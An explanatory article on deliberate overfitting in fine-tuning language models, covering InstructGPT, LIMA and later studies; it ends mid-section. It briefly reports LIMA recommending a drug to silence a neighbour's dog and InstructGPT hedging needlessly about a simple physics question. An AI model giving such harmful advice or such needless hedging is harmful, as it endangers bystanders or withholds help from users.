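# Deliberate overfitting and generalisation in instruction and persona tuning of language models

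## Overfitting and generalisation in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains a language model further on a small, chosen set of examples after it has learned from a very large body of general text. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant, or to give a model a persona, meaning a consistent pattern of behaviour that a short description captures ("Beethoven", "nerdy", "flattering"). A model overfits when it trains so long that it fits the incidental details of its examples and predicts other text worse. Textbooks treat this as a fault, but some developers of assistants and role-playing models practise deliberate overfitting, training past that point because people judge the resulting text to be better. LIMA (2023) trained an assistant on 1,000 examples and tolerated rising perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, on text outside the training set. Character-LLM (2023),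 a method for imitating historical figures, overfitted on purpose.

Fine-tuning on a few hundred or a few thousand examples can improve a model generally. It can also narrow the model to the kind of text in those examples, or give it a habit that appears in unwanted contexts. Telling these outcomes apart takes some care, because the usual warning sign of overfitting, rising validation loss, doesn't directly measure the quality of what the model writes.

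### What training minimises

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During pretraining, developers run the model over enormous amounts of text, including web pages and books, and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token.

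Fine-tuning continues this procedure on new data. Each example in instruction tuning pairs a request with a good answer, while the examples in persona tuning show a character or a manner. Instruction tuning keeps the loss function of pretraining and changes only the text, according to *Large Language Models*, a textbook chapter from Stanford University. Many assistants are then trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer is scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

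An epoch is one full pass through the training examples. Fine-tuning datasets are small enough to repeat. *EvoLM* (2025), a study of how training choices shape language models, reports that about three epochs is common.

The loss is the model's average prediction error. At each position it takes the probability that the model gave to the correct token, and then averages the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

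$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Here T is the number of tokens, w_t is the token at position t, and p is the model's probability for that token given the preceding ones. A probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, and a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a few confident errors can dominate the average.

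Perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L} = P(w_1,\dots,w_T)^{-1/T}$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it faced ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity and loss always rise and fall together.

### Overfitting in the textbook sense

Developers check whether a model generalises by periodically computing its loss on text kept out of training. Early on, the training loss and this held-out loss fall together. Later, the training loss keeps falling while the held-out loss flattens and then rises. The chapter *Fundamentals of ML* in *Deep Learning with Python* attributes this divergence to the model starting to learn patterns that are specific to the training data and misleading elsewhere. For example, if the word "cherimoya" occurs in only one film review and that review is negative, a classifier may learn to treat every mention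 of the fruit as a sign of a negative review.

The same chapter shows that training loss alone is a poor measure of generalisation. When the labels on a set of handwritten digits are shuffled so that they no longer relate to the images, the training loss still falls. The held-out loss does not improve at all, because there is nothing to generalise.

Developers have three standard remedies for overfitting: early stopping, dropout and weight decay. With early stopping, they end training around the point where held-out loss is lowest, or go back to the model saved there. Calvin University's lecture slides *Learning Recap and Avoiding Overfitting* define the other two, which change the training itself. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations inside the network to zero, so that no prediction can depend on only a few of them. Weight decay adds a penalty for large weights.

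Early stopping can work well on language models too. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) reports that, in fine-tuning on programming problems, held-out loss was 0.409 after one epoch, 0.389 after two, 0.444 after three and 0.501 after five. The second epoch was also among the best tested on a practical measure, the share of problems solved at least once in a hundred attempts. Anyone who trains past the minimum loss therefore needs a reason to expect a different result.

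### How the loss can rise while the output holds up

Suppose the human author of a held-out text wrote the word B at some point, so B is the reference there. Before further training, the model slightly favours another word, A. After further training, it favours A overwhelmingly.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Probability of B (the reference) | 0.35 | 0.01 |
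| Probability of all other words | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Loss on B | 1.05 | 4.61 |
| Perplexity at this position | 2.9 | 100 |
| Most probable word | A | A |

Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable word, produces A in both cases, even though the loss has more than quadrupled.

If the software instead draws the next word at random according to the probabilities, the output does change, perhaps for the better. The chance of a word other than A or B drops from 25% to 4%. Stanford University's chapter attributes the odd sentences in randomly sampled text to such words, which are each improbable but together quite likely. Readers should prefer the second model if A is as good a word as B, but if only B is right, the second model is almost certain to be wrong and its high loss reflects a real fault. The loss cannot distinguish these cases because it compares the model with one reference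 text, and most open-ended requests have many good answers.

Averaging widens the gap. If training raises the probability of nine out of ten held-out tokens from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowers that of the tenth from 0.35 to 0.001, the average loss rises from 0.73 to 0.79, even though the model predicts nine of the ten tokens much better.

Howard and Whitaker (2023) report this pattern in *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, where they fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice science questions. The training loss fell in steps at the end of each epoch, from 0.8 to 0.5 and then to below 0.2, which they took as a sign that the model was memorising questions after one or two exposures. In a later three-epoch run, the held-out loss jumped in the final epoch, but the competition's measure, which gives credit when the right answer ranks among the model's top three, kept improving. They attribute the higher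 loss to over-confidence, since the model gave extreme probabilities to both right and wrong answers, and the wrong ones drove up the loss.

*Switchcraft* (2026), which fine-tunes a small classifier to choose among AI models for a task, shows the result more cleanly, using 20 runs from different random starting points. Held-out loss reached its minimum at epochs 4 to 5. The F1 score, which depends only on which side of a threshold each prediction falls, continued to rise slightly and levelled off at about 0.91 over epochs 7 to 12. However, calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, got worse, which matters to anyone who uses the probabilities themselves.

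Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of the mechanism, from pretraining, in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*. The paper is mainly about models that fill in masked words in any order, but they also trained an ordinary left-to-right model with a billion parameters for 64 epochs on the same 1.5 billion tokens. Multiple-choice benchmarks usually count the option with the lowest loss as the model's answer, so accuracy depends on relative losses, whereas held-out loss is absolute. Once the model began to overfit, its loss rose on both correct and incorrect options, but faster on the incorrect ones, so the gap between them kept widening and accuracy kept improving. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the loss on the right answer rises from 2 to 3 and the loss on a wrong answer rises from 2.5 to 4, the model predicts both less well, but the gap between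 them doubles from 0.5 to 1.

Ni and colleagues hypothesise that something similar holds for free-form writing, where misplaced confidence about inessential words may do little harm. They also found that ability eventually declines, typically long after held-out loss starts to rise. Rising loss is therefore an early sign of this decline, and how much longer training can continue before ability suffers needs to be measured case by case.

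Exposure bias may also contribute to the gap, particularly for long answers. This is the mismatch between training, where the model receives the correct preceding tokens at every position, and use, where it continues from its own output, including any mistakes. Developers also supply the correct tokens when they compute held-out loss. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), which fine-tunes models on long worked solutions in mathematics and programming, reports that accuracy rose from the first epoch to the fifth and levelled off around the fifth or sixth. It suggests that some overfitting may help long reasoning, probably because of exposure bias. This is plausible because a model that rarely picks an unlikely token has fewer chances to go wrong, but a rising accuracy curve cannot show that exposure bias is the cause.

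Held-out loss can still help in choosing between training methods. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared eight ways of training a 150-million-parameter model and found that methods with lower held-out loss generally had higher benchmark accuracy, although the two rankings did not match exactly. It evaluated each model at its lowest held-out loss, so it does not show what happens when a model is trained past that point.

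*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) finds that more epochs of supervised fine-tuning steadily improved scores while held-out loss rose sharply. The models with higher held-out loss then gained less from later reinforcement learning, and the best final model was usually not the one that had scored best after fine-tuning. Developers can perhaps ignore held-out loss if they plan to ship the fine-tuned model, but probably should not if they plan to train it further.

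### The precedent in InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which turned the text predictor GPT-3 into a model that follows requests, used deliberate overfitting in instruction tuning before LIMA. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with answers written by contractors. Held-out loss showed overfitting after one epoch, but the team trained for 16, with a dropout rate of 0.2, because more epochs improved both human preference ratings and the score from a reward model, a separate network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. They also chose their final supervised models by reward-model score because they had found that it predicted human preference better than held-out loss did.

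Ouyang and colleagues compare this early overfitting to a finding from an earlier OpenAI project, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), which trained its supervised models for one epoch. The number of epochs rose from one to 16 because the measure of success changed from predicting the contractors' exact words to producing answers that people like.

The InstructGPT team used the 16-epoch recipe only for the supervised models that served as a comparison. They trained the reward model for one epoch because it was "quite sensitive to the number of epochs" and its held-out loss worsened quickly with more. The models that went on to reinforcement learning, and became the well-known InstructGPT, first had two epochs of supervised fine-tuning with 10% pretraining data mixed in, at learning rates that kept held-out loss low. The 16-epoch models are good evidence that human ratings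 can improve long after held-out loss starts to rise. The lighter fine-tuning of the other models fits the later finding that heavy overfitting is a poor preparation for reinforcement learning.

### Four questions behind one word

A fine-tuned model can "generalise" in at least four senses, and it may do well in one and badly in another. Studies of small-data and persona tuning typically test one or two of them. Loss on text held out from the fine-tuning set measures only how well the model predicts new text of the kind it was trained on. InstructGPT provides examples of all four senses, but mostly from its reinforcement-learning models, so the examples below clarify the senses and are not evidence about the effect of training for 16 epochs.

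One test of generalisation is whether a model can handle new prompts of the kind it trained on, which researchers call in-domain prompts. Ouyang and colleagues tested this with prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training, and their evaluators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons.

One test of generalisation is whether a fine-tuned model can handle out-of-domain prompts, meaning kinds of task it was not trained on. More than 96% of the InstructGPT training data was in English, yet the model could often follow requests in other languages and answer questions about code. It also frequently replied in English to requests in another language. The team gave examples of this behaviour but did not measure it. *EvoLM* compared in-domain and out-of-domain performance by fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter model on 100,000 examples for between 1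 and 32 epochs. In-domain scores rose until about the eighth epoch and then levelled off, while out-of-domain scores peaked between the second and fourth and then fell. A developer who tested only in-domain would have seen scores improve for several epochs without noticing that out-of-domain performance was getting worse.

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at tasks it could already do. This is known as forgetting, and it differs from failure on a new task. After reinforcement learning, InstructGPT scored worse than GPT-3 on several reading-comprehension and translation benchmarks, a decline that the team called an "alignment tax". Mixing pretraining text back into the training made the declines smaller on every benchmark, but the model still trailed GPT-3 on some of them.

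Persona spread here means that a trained trait appears where nobody trained it, either on new subjects or under a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) that asks for something else. Such spread can be welcome, as when politeness carries over from one topic to the next. A less welcome example is InstructGPT's reply to a question about firing a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed. It answered that there was no way to predict the result accurately, and went through the size of the ball, the material of the pumpkin and the distance between them. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the habit came partly from their instructions, which told the contractors to reward humility about what one knows.

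## LIMA: an assistant trained on 1,000 examples

InstructGPT's supervised models learned from about 13,000 prompts. The following year, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained an assistant on 1,000 examples in *LIMA*, short for "Less Is More for Alignment". Alignment here means training a pretrained model to answer as its users want. The paper, written mostly by researchers at Meta AI, was presented at NeurIPS 2023. They used supervised fine-tuning alone to find out how much of an assistant's ability comes from pretraining.

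### The examples

The team wanted widely varied requests, all answered in the same helpful-assistant style. They took 750 of the examples from community websites and wrote or lightly edited the other 250.

| Source | Examples | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
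| Reddit, stories and poems | 150 | 274 |
| Written by the team | 200 | 334 |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 92 |

The wikiHow articles, which explain everyday tasks in steps, make up a fifth of the examples but about half of the roughly 750,000 tokens. Since the loss is an average over tokens, these articles probably influenced the model out of proportion to their number.

Zhou and colleagues sampled Stack Exchange, a network of 179 question-and-answer sites on subjects from programming to cooking, so that the largest sites would not dominate. They took high-scoring questions and kept the top answer only if it scored at least 10. They then discarded answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, were written in the first person, or referred to other answers. Popular replies on Reddit are often jokes, so the team chose its Reddit examples by hand, from a forum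 where people write fiction to a given premise. The team also took one example from each of 50 tasks in Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks such as summarising and paraphrasing.

For the last 200 examples, team members wrote both the prompts and the answers. Many of these answers begin by acknowledging the question, a consistent format that improved results in early trials. The training set also contains 13 harmful or offensive prompts, for which the team wrote full or partial refusals with an explanation.

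A second group within the team wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, and the other 70 came from Reddit. The two groups had significant contact before they started writing, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the data reflects some shared assumptions. The test prompts were not in the training data, but they were probably more similar to the training prompts than a stranger's requests would have been.

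### The training run

Zhou and colleagues trained the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's pretrained model, for 15 epochs in batches of 32 examples. The weights change once per batch, so an epoch took about 31 updates and the whole run about 470. Following InstructGPT, they used dropout, at a rate that rose from zero in the bottom layer to 0.3 in the top one. They also applied weight decay.

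The LIMA team used a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from between the 5th and 10th epochs, rather than the model from the end of the run. Perplexity had not tracked answer quality, so they chose the checkpoint by reading the model's answers to 50 further prompts. They tolerated overfitting but did not seek it, since dropout, weight decay and an intermediate checkpoint all limit it. They also had no later stage of reinforcement learning, where *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* found that overfitted models do worse.

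Fifty prompts may be too few to find the best checkpoint. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) studied checkpoint selection in 60 runs of roughly 250 to 750 updates on mathematics problems. They picked the checkpoint that solved the most held-out problems and then tested it on new ones. Using about 300 held-out problems instead of 32 raised accuracy by 0.32 percentage points. Even so, the chosen checkpoint was on average only 0.01 points better than the last one (95% confidence interval −0.33 to 0.35). Mathematical answers are easier to mark than an assistant's prose, so it is unclear whether LIMA's hand-picked checkpoint was better than the final one.

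### Comparisons with other assistants

For each of the 300 test prompts, crowd workers saw one answer from LIMA and one from another assistant. They could choose either as significantly better, or neither. The other answers date from April 2023 and came from five models:

- Alpaca 65B, the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 automatically generated examples
- DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback
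- Google's Bard
- Anthropic's Claude
- OpenAI's GPT-4

| LIMA compared with | LIMA better | Neither | LIMA worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% |

Zhou and colleagues add the first two columns together and report that LIMA's answers were equal to or preferred over GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Bard's in 58% and DaVinci003's in 65%. An online critique, *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, argues that this makes LIMA look stronger than it was. It estimates that, with ties removed, people would have preferred GPT-4 in 71% of cases and Bard in 55%. One commenter replied that GPT-4 was a very hard standard for comparison because it was the best model available.

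The team repeated the comparison with GPT-4 as the judge and found largely the same pattern. On a shared set of 50 cases, GPT-4 agreed with the crowd workers 78% of the time, and the crowd workers agreed with one another 82% of the time.

LIMA and Alpaca were fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, so comparing them gives good evidence that 1,000 carefully curated examples can beat 52,000 automatically generated ones. The other four assistants started from different pretrained models, so their differences from LIMA could come from pretraining, fine-tuning or both.

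### New kinds of request

The team also graded 50 randomly chosen answers itself. It judged that 50% were excellent, 38% passed and 12% failed to meet the request. However, 43 of the 50 prompts had a training example in a somewhat similar format. To test out-of-domain prompts, Zhou and colleagues added 13 new ones to the other seven. Of these 20 answers, 45% were excellent, 35% passed and 20% failed.

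For one out-of-domain prompt, LIMA wrote the requested stand-up routine about a power company in the style of the comedian George Carlin. When a user asked it to order a pizza, it wrote ordering instructions with a placeholder instead of a link, and added a note that it could not place the order itself.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that LIMA performs about as well on unfamiliar kinds of request as on familiar ones, though they note that the sample is small. LIMA failed on four of the 20 unfamiliar requests, which is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 8% to 42%. The rate may therefore be no higher than on familiar requests, or it may be three times as high.

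Conversation was another unfamiliar task, since every training example had only one request and one answer. In ten live conversations, LIMA referred sensibly to earlier turns, but in six it failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges. The team then added 30 example dialogues and trained again from the original LLaMA. With the same opening prompts, the share of excellent turns rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. When a user asked the first model to turn its answer about time travel into a fictional essay, it mostly repeated the answer, while the retrained model wrote a story set in ancient Egypt.

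Zhou and colleagues infer that the model's conversational ability came from pretraining and that the thirty dialogues brought it out. This is reasonable, since thirty dialogues seem far too few to teach conversation from nothing. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the team measured it on ten conversations and did the grading itself.

An even smaller addition, of six examples, helped LIMA follow a requested layout. Early versions often failed when a prompt specified the structure of the answer, so the team added examples with such requirements, including a product page with set headings. It then asked for a coffee-shop marketing plan under five given headings, although no training example contained a marketing plan. A model trained on the other 994 examples ignored most of the headings and wrote an executive summary for an invented café, whereas the model trained on all 1,000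 went through the headings in order.

The paper demonstrates this result with two prompts but gives no scores. The result complicates the claim that less is more, because the 994 good examples left out a common kind of request, and the model handled such requests poorly until the team added examples of them.

### Variety, quality and quantity

Zhou and colleagues ran separate experiments on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to find out which properties of the data mattered. They used at least 2,000 examples each time because smaller sets gave less stable results. ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of five answers to each test prompt on a scale from 1 to 6.

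| 2,000 training examples from | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, filtered for quality and style | 3.83 |
| Stack Exchange, unfiltered | 3.33 |
| wikiHow | 3.49 |

Filtering improved the grade by half a point. Zhou and colleagues attribute filtered Stack Exchange's lead over wikiHow to its more varied prompts, since all wikiHow prompts ask how to do something. They acknowledge that the two sites differ in other ways too, and average answer length is one of these differences.

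The grades stayed flat when the team increased the filtered Stack Exchange set from 2,000 to 32,000 examples. All of the additional examples came from the same source, so a similar number of examples of new kinds might still have helped.

Earlier results from the InstructGPT work suggested that the choice of examples can matter more than their number. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Both models received lower ratings than the supervised model trained on about 13,000 prompts. They attributed this partly to public collections favouring tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for.

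ChatGPT's grades should be treated with some caution because a model can gain a point through layout alone. Zhou and colleagues told ChatGPT to reserve the top grade for answers made easy to read by headings, bullet points or numbered lists, and to give a "very helpful" but poorly organised answer a 5. Better layout may therefore account for some of the benefit of filtering, although a tidy layout was also part of the style the team wanted to teach.

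### Rising perplexity and better grades

Appendix B of the LIMA paper contains its evidence on overfitting. Zhou and colleagues measured the 65-billion-parameter model's perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples during training, and had ChatGPT grade its answers on the same six-point scale. Perplexity and grades both rose with further training. The team saw similar trends in models with 7 and 30 billion parameters and with other mixtures of training data.

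The appendix calls this an "anticorrelation" because the model became worse at predicting the held-out text as its answers improved. The term can confuse readers, since both numbers go up. The improvement was modest, with plotted grades ranging only from about 3.9 to 4.2.

The rise in perplexity could reflect ordinary overfitting, but it could also reflect the intended change of style. An assistant might begin with "Here are some interesting facts", while an expert on a forum might go straight to a counterexample. As a model learns to write like the assistant, it assigns the forum answer a lower probability, so perplexity rises even if the model has memorised nothing. Stack Exchange supplied only about a third of LIMA's training tokens, so the held-out text resembled only part of the training data.

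Loss on held-out answers in the assistant's own style would help separate these explanations, because a change of style should not raise it. The team had no reference answers for its 50 development prompts, so it could not measure this loss on them. Appendix B shows that perplexity on forum text was a poor way to choose a checkpoint for this assistant, but not how far LIMA had overfitted to the style it was being taught.

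LIMA also cannot show that overfitting improved the answers. Perplexity and answer quality both changed as training continued, so the additional training may have improved the answers while overfitting was a harmless side effect. Later experiments that train models to near-zero loss provide more direct evidence about the cause.

The same gap between loss and quality appears with better-matched held-out data. *Instruct-SkillMix* (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 4,000 examples for 15 epochs and held out 100 examples from the same dataset. Loss on those examples was lowest at epoch 2, but the model's win rate in comparisons with other answers, corrected for length, was highest at epoch 11. A mismatch between forum text and assistant text cannot explain this result.

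The gap also appears on tasks with definite right answers. In 75 runs, mostly on mathematics, Chang and colleagues found that the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss was slightly less accurate than the last one, by an average of 0.76 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.32).

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues tested what they call the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, a model learns many ways of writing in pretraining, and fine-tuning selects the one an assistant should use. If so, a fairly small set of examples should be enough for alignment, and they argue that LIMA's results strongly support the hypothesis.

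The results fit the hypothesis, especially the large effects of 30 dialogues and six formatting examples, but they are weaker as a test of it. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that the hypothesis does not precisely define "knowledge", "capabilities" or "subdistribution of formats". Following a requested layout, for example, could count as either a format or a capability. The experiments also never measure what the model knew before and after fine-tuning. *MetaAI: less is less for alignment* criticises the team for running no standard benchmarks. A commenter replied that human evaluation is generally better because benchmark questions may have leaked into the training data. That is a fair reason to use human judgement to measure helpfulness, but people's preferences are a poor measure of knowledge.

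In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, yet tuning on a broad set of ChatGPT conversations did not improve scores on any benchmark they tried. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy structure, and raters without expert knowledge missed the errors. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends, so LIMA's second round of judging, which used GPT-4, does not rule out this problem.

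*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found a similar bias in how people rate answers. One group of crowd workers marked specific errors and another gave overall scores. Factual errors lowered the overall scores much less than refusals did. When an answer sounded assertive, crowd workers also missed more of the factual errors that the researchers found in their own checks.

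Neither finding refutes the hypothesis. Gudibande and colleagues agree that a model's abilities come mainly from pretraining, because their benchmark scores rose with a larger pretrained model but not with more imitation data. Their work measures knowledge directly, so it is stronger evidence on this point than LIMA's preference ratings. Later researchers have tested the hypothesis with reasoning tasks and larger instruction sets.

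LIMA's reliability is a separate weakness. Zhou and colleagues judged 80% of its answers to 30 sensitive test prompts safe, but only six out of ten when the prompt had malicious intent. Asked what to slip into a neighbour's dog's food to stop it barking, LIMA recommended a drug and explained how to give it. The team did not rate the safety of other assistants' answers to these prompts, so the 80% has no baseline. They also concede that LIMA is less robust than commercial products, because an unlucky random sample or an adversarial prompt can often produce a weak answer.

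How much this counts against the hypothesis depends on what "enough" examples are supposed to achieve. *MetaAI: less is less for alignment* argues that a small set of good answers cannot make a model safe, because the same examples would also fit a harmful character that behaves well for now. A commenter objected that eliminating bad answers was never part of the hypothesis. The author conceded that Zhou and colleagues do not define how well a model must be tuned, and that answering safely 80% of the time might meet their standard.

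## Tests of whether a small instruction set is enough

LIMA's main evidence was that people liked its answers. Other researchers have since fine-tuned different models on the same 1,000 examples and measured things that preference ratings can miss, including mathematical and factual accuracy. One team also changed the loss so that the model overfitted less, which gives direct evidence on whether overfitting helps.

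### Benchmarks and preferences

In *LIMIT*, Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) compared LIMA's examples with instruction sets more than fifty times larger. They fine-tuned two open models from MosaicML, MPT-7B and MPT-30B. The larger set was Instruct-v1 (59,300 examples) for the 7B model and Instruct-v3 (56,200) for the 30B model. Most answers in these two sets are shorter than a paragraph, and Instruct-v3 has many questions about long passages. They also trained on random subsets of the larger sets, and on a subset combined with LIMA.

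Each model was scored on 34 benchmarks, with accuracy rescaled so that random guessing scores zero. On a test where guessing gives 25%, for example, an accuracy of 30% becomes (0.30 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or about 0.07. GPT-4 also compared each model's answers to LIMA's 300 test prompts with those of the LIMA-tuned model of the same size.

| Training examples | 7B: benchmark average | 7B: wins against LIMA model | 30B: benchmark average | 30B: wins against LIMA model |
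|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | – | 0.429 | – |
| LIMA (1,000) | 0.341 | – | 0.439 | – |
| Random Instruct subset (5,000 for 7B, 1,000 for 30B) | 0.356 | 41% | 0.466 | 21% |
| The same subset plus LIMA | 0.349 | 65% | 0.452 | 47% |
| Full Instruct set | 0.360 | 45% | 0.461 | 39% |

A small instruction set was enough for both benchmark scores and GPT-4's preferences, but each needed a different set. The 30B model scored as well on the benchmarks after training on 1,000 random Instruct-v3 examples as after training on all 56,200, but GPT-4 preferred the LIMA model's answers about four times out of five. Most of the 30B model's benchmark gain came from reading comprehension, which Instruct-v3 covers heavily. Its reading comprehension score was 0.484 before fine-tuning, 0.582 after training on the random subset and 0.456 after training on LIMA.

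GPT-4 also preferred the LIMA models on 300 prompts from Instruct-v3's own test set, so its preference did not depend on LIMA's style of prompt. However, the LIMA models wrote longer answers with more bullet points, and Jha and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may favour such answers.

The team trained each model once, so small differences in the table, such as 0.466 against 0.461, may be chance. They also chose each checkpoint by its score on the same benchmarks they reported, which probably inflates the scores of all the fine-tuned models a little. The best checkpoint came after two of ten epochs with the full sets, and after four or six with the small ones. Some repetition of a small set therefore did not hurt benchmark scores, but the team did not report held-out loss, so it is unclear whether those checkpoints had overfitted.

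### When accuracy and win rate disagree

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) compared accuracy and preference on the same questions. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and separately on 1,000 examples of the task they were testing. The tasks were GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and SubQA, whose questions take two steps. For instance, a model must identify the star of the film *Kiss and Tell* as Shirley Temple before it can say which government post she held. They then had GPT-4o compare the two models' answers, using LIMA's own judging prompt.

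| | Mathematics | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after LIMA | 14.7% | 21% |
| Accuracy after task examples | 46.5% | 36% |
| GPT-4o preferred the LIMA model's answer | 84.4% | 20% |
| GPT-4o preferred the task model's answer | under 2% | 57% |
| Neither | 14.2% | 23% |

In mathematics, the model that was right a third as often won almost every comparison that wasn't a tie. Raghavendra and colleagues attribute this to the judge's preference for chatbot-style answers. The task examples teach the model to answer with short sub-questions and sums that end in a number, which looks less helpful than an explanation in full prose. On the two-step questions, the more accurate model also won more often. A developer who has only the win rate therefore cannot tell whether it tracks correctness. The usual case for deliberate overfitting rests on such preference comparisons, so it is weaker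 wherever an assistant has to get sums right.

The experiment is less informative about LIMA's recipe as a whole. The task models trained on questions of the same kind and format as their test, whereas LIMA contains hardly any school mathematics. Every model also trained for only three epochs, compared with 15 in the original LIMA run. The accuracy gap shows that 1,000 general examples are a poor substitute for 1,000 relevant ones, but it doesn't show what effect longer training on LIMA would have had.

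### What tuning adds and what it copies

Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. For each token in a tuned model's answer, they checked whether the pretrained model would have chosen the same token at that point. After LoRA it usually would have, and the differences clustered in the first 5% of each sentence, in words such as "However". Full fine-tuning changed word choices throughout the sentence.

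GPT-4 Turbo graded the answers to 800 prompts from 1 to 5. These are some of the grades for LLaMA-2 7B:

| Training set | LoRA: helpfulness | LoRA: factuality | Full: helpfulness | Full: factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA, 1,000 | 2.89 | 2.94 | 2.47 | 2.32 |
| Alpaca, 1,000 | 3.17 | 3.30 | 2.25 | 2.46 |
| Alpaca, 52,000 | 3.36 | 3.42 | 2.57 | 2.07 |
| Tülu, 1,000 | 3.46 | 3.48 | 2.17 | 2.13 |
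| Tülu, 326,000 | 3.85 | 3.72 | 3.24 | 3.35 |

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning on datasets like Alpaca and Tülu does not improve a model's knowledge or skills, and that more data does not help when tuning with LoRA. Alpaca's answers come from an OpenAI model, and Tülu is a mixture of many public instruction sets. The paper's strongest evidence is that LoRA on 1,000 Tülu examples produced answers that were slightly more factual than those from full fine-tuning on all 326,000.

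Their second conclusion is stronger than the grades support. The larger Tülu set raised helpfulness by 0.39 points with LoRA and factuality by 1.22 points with full fine-tuning. LIMA's carefully chosen examples also did worse under LoRA than 1,000 examples from either of the other sets, although a GPT-4 judge may favour Tülu because it includes answers written by GPT-4.

The training settings may also have made full fine-tuning look worse than it is. The team used a learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, five times higher than Raghavendra and colleagues used for models of similar size. With Mistral 7B, full fine-tuning on Alpaca lowered helpfulness to 1.04, almost the lowest possible grade, while LoRA reached 4.30. Such a large drop suggests unsuitable training settings more than a general limit of instruction tuning.

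The study's evidence on copying is more persuasive. When the team asked a fully fine-tuned model to name the smallest breed of dog, it answered "Cheshire Cat". Its training set, Dolly, contained a list of famous cartoon cats that ended with that name. The model gave the same answer to two rewordings of the question, while the LoRA version named the Chihuahua.

Four expert evaluators marked false or unhelpful phrases in answers from models trained on LIMA and Dolly, and looked for the origin of each phrase. They traced 87% of 1,000 such phrases from fully fine-tuned models to a training example on a related subject, but only 13.9% of 500 from models trained with LoRA. These links rest on the evaluators' judgement. A firmer test would be to remove the suspected example, retrain the model and check whether the error disappears.

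Models can copy the length of their training answers as well as the wording. LIMA's answers are long, and a LLaMA-2 7B model trained on them tends to keep writing after it has no more facts to add. When asked what Kevlar is made of, the model described it as a synthetic fibre related to nylon, then listed uses from bullet-resistant vests to suspenders and stockings, and repeated the list until it reached the length limit.

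Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 shorten LIMA's answers and trained a new model on them. They report that factuality rose from 2.32 to 3.16, but their breakdown by type of task does not show a similar improvement, and the new model scored lower on information-seeking and reasoning questions. Their individual examples show that long training answers can encourage padding, but how much shortening them helps is uncertain.

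### Adding the request to the loss

In ordinary instruction tuning, the model reads the request but the loss counts only the tokens of the answer. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, made the model learn to predict the request too. For a request with tokens r₁ to r_m and an answer with tokens a₁ to a_n, the ordinary loss is:

$$L_{\text{answer}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p(a_j \mid r_1,\dots,r_m,a_1,\dots,a_{j-1})$$

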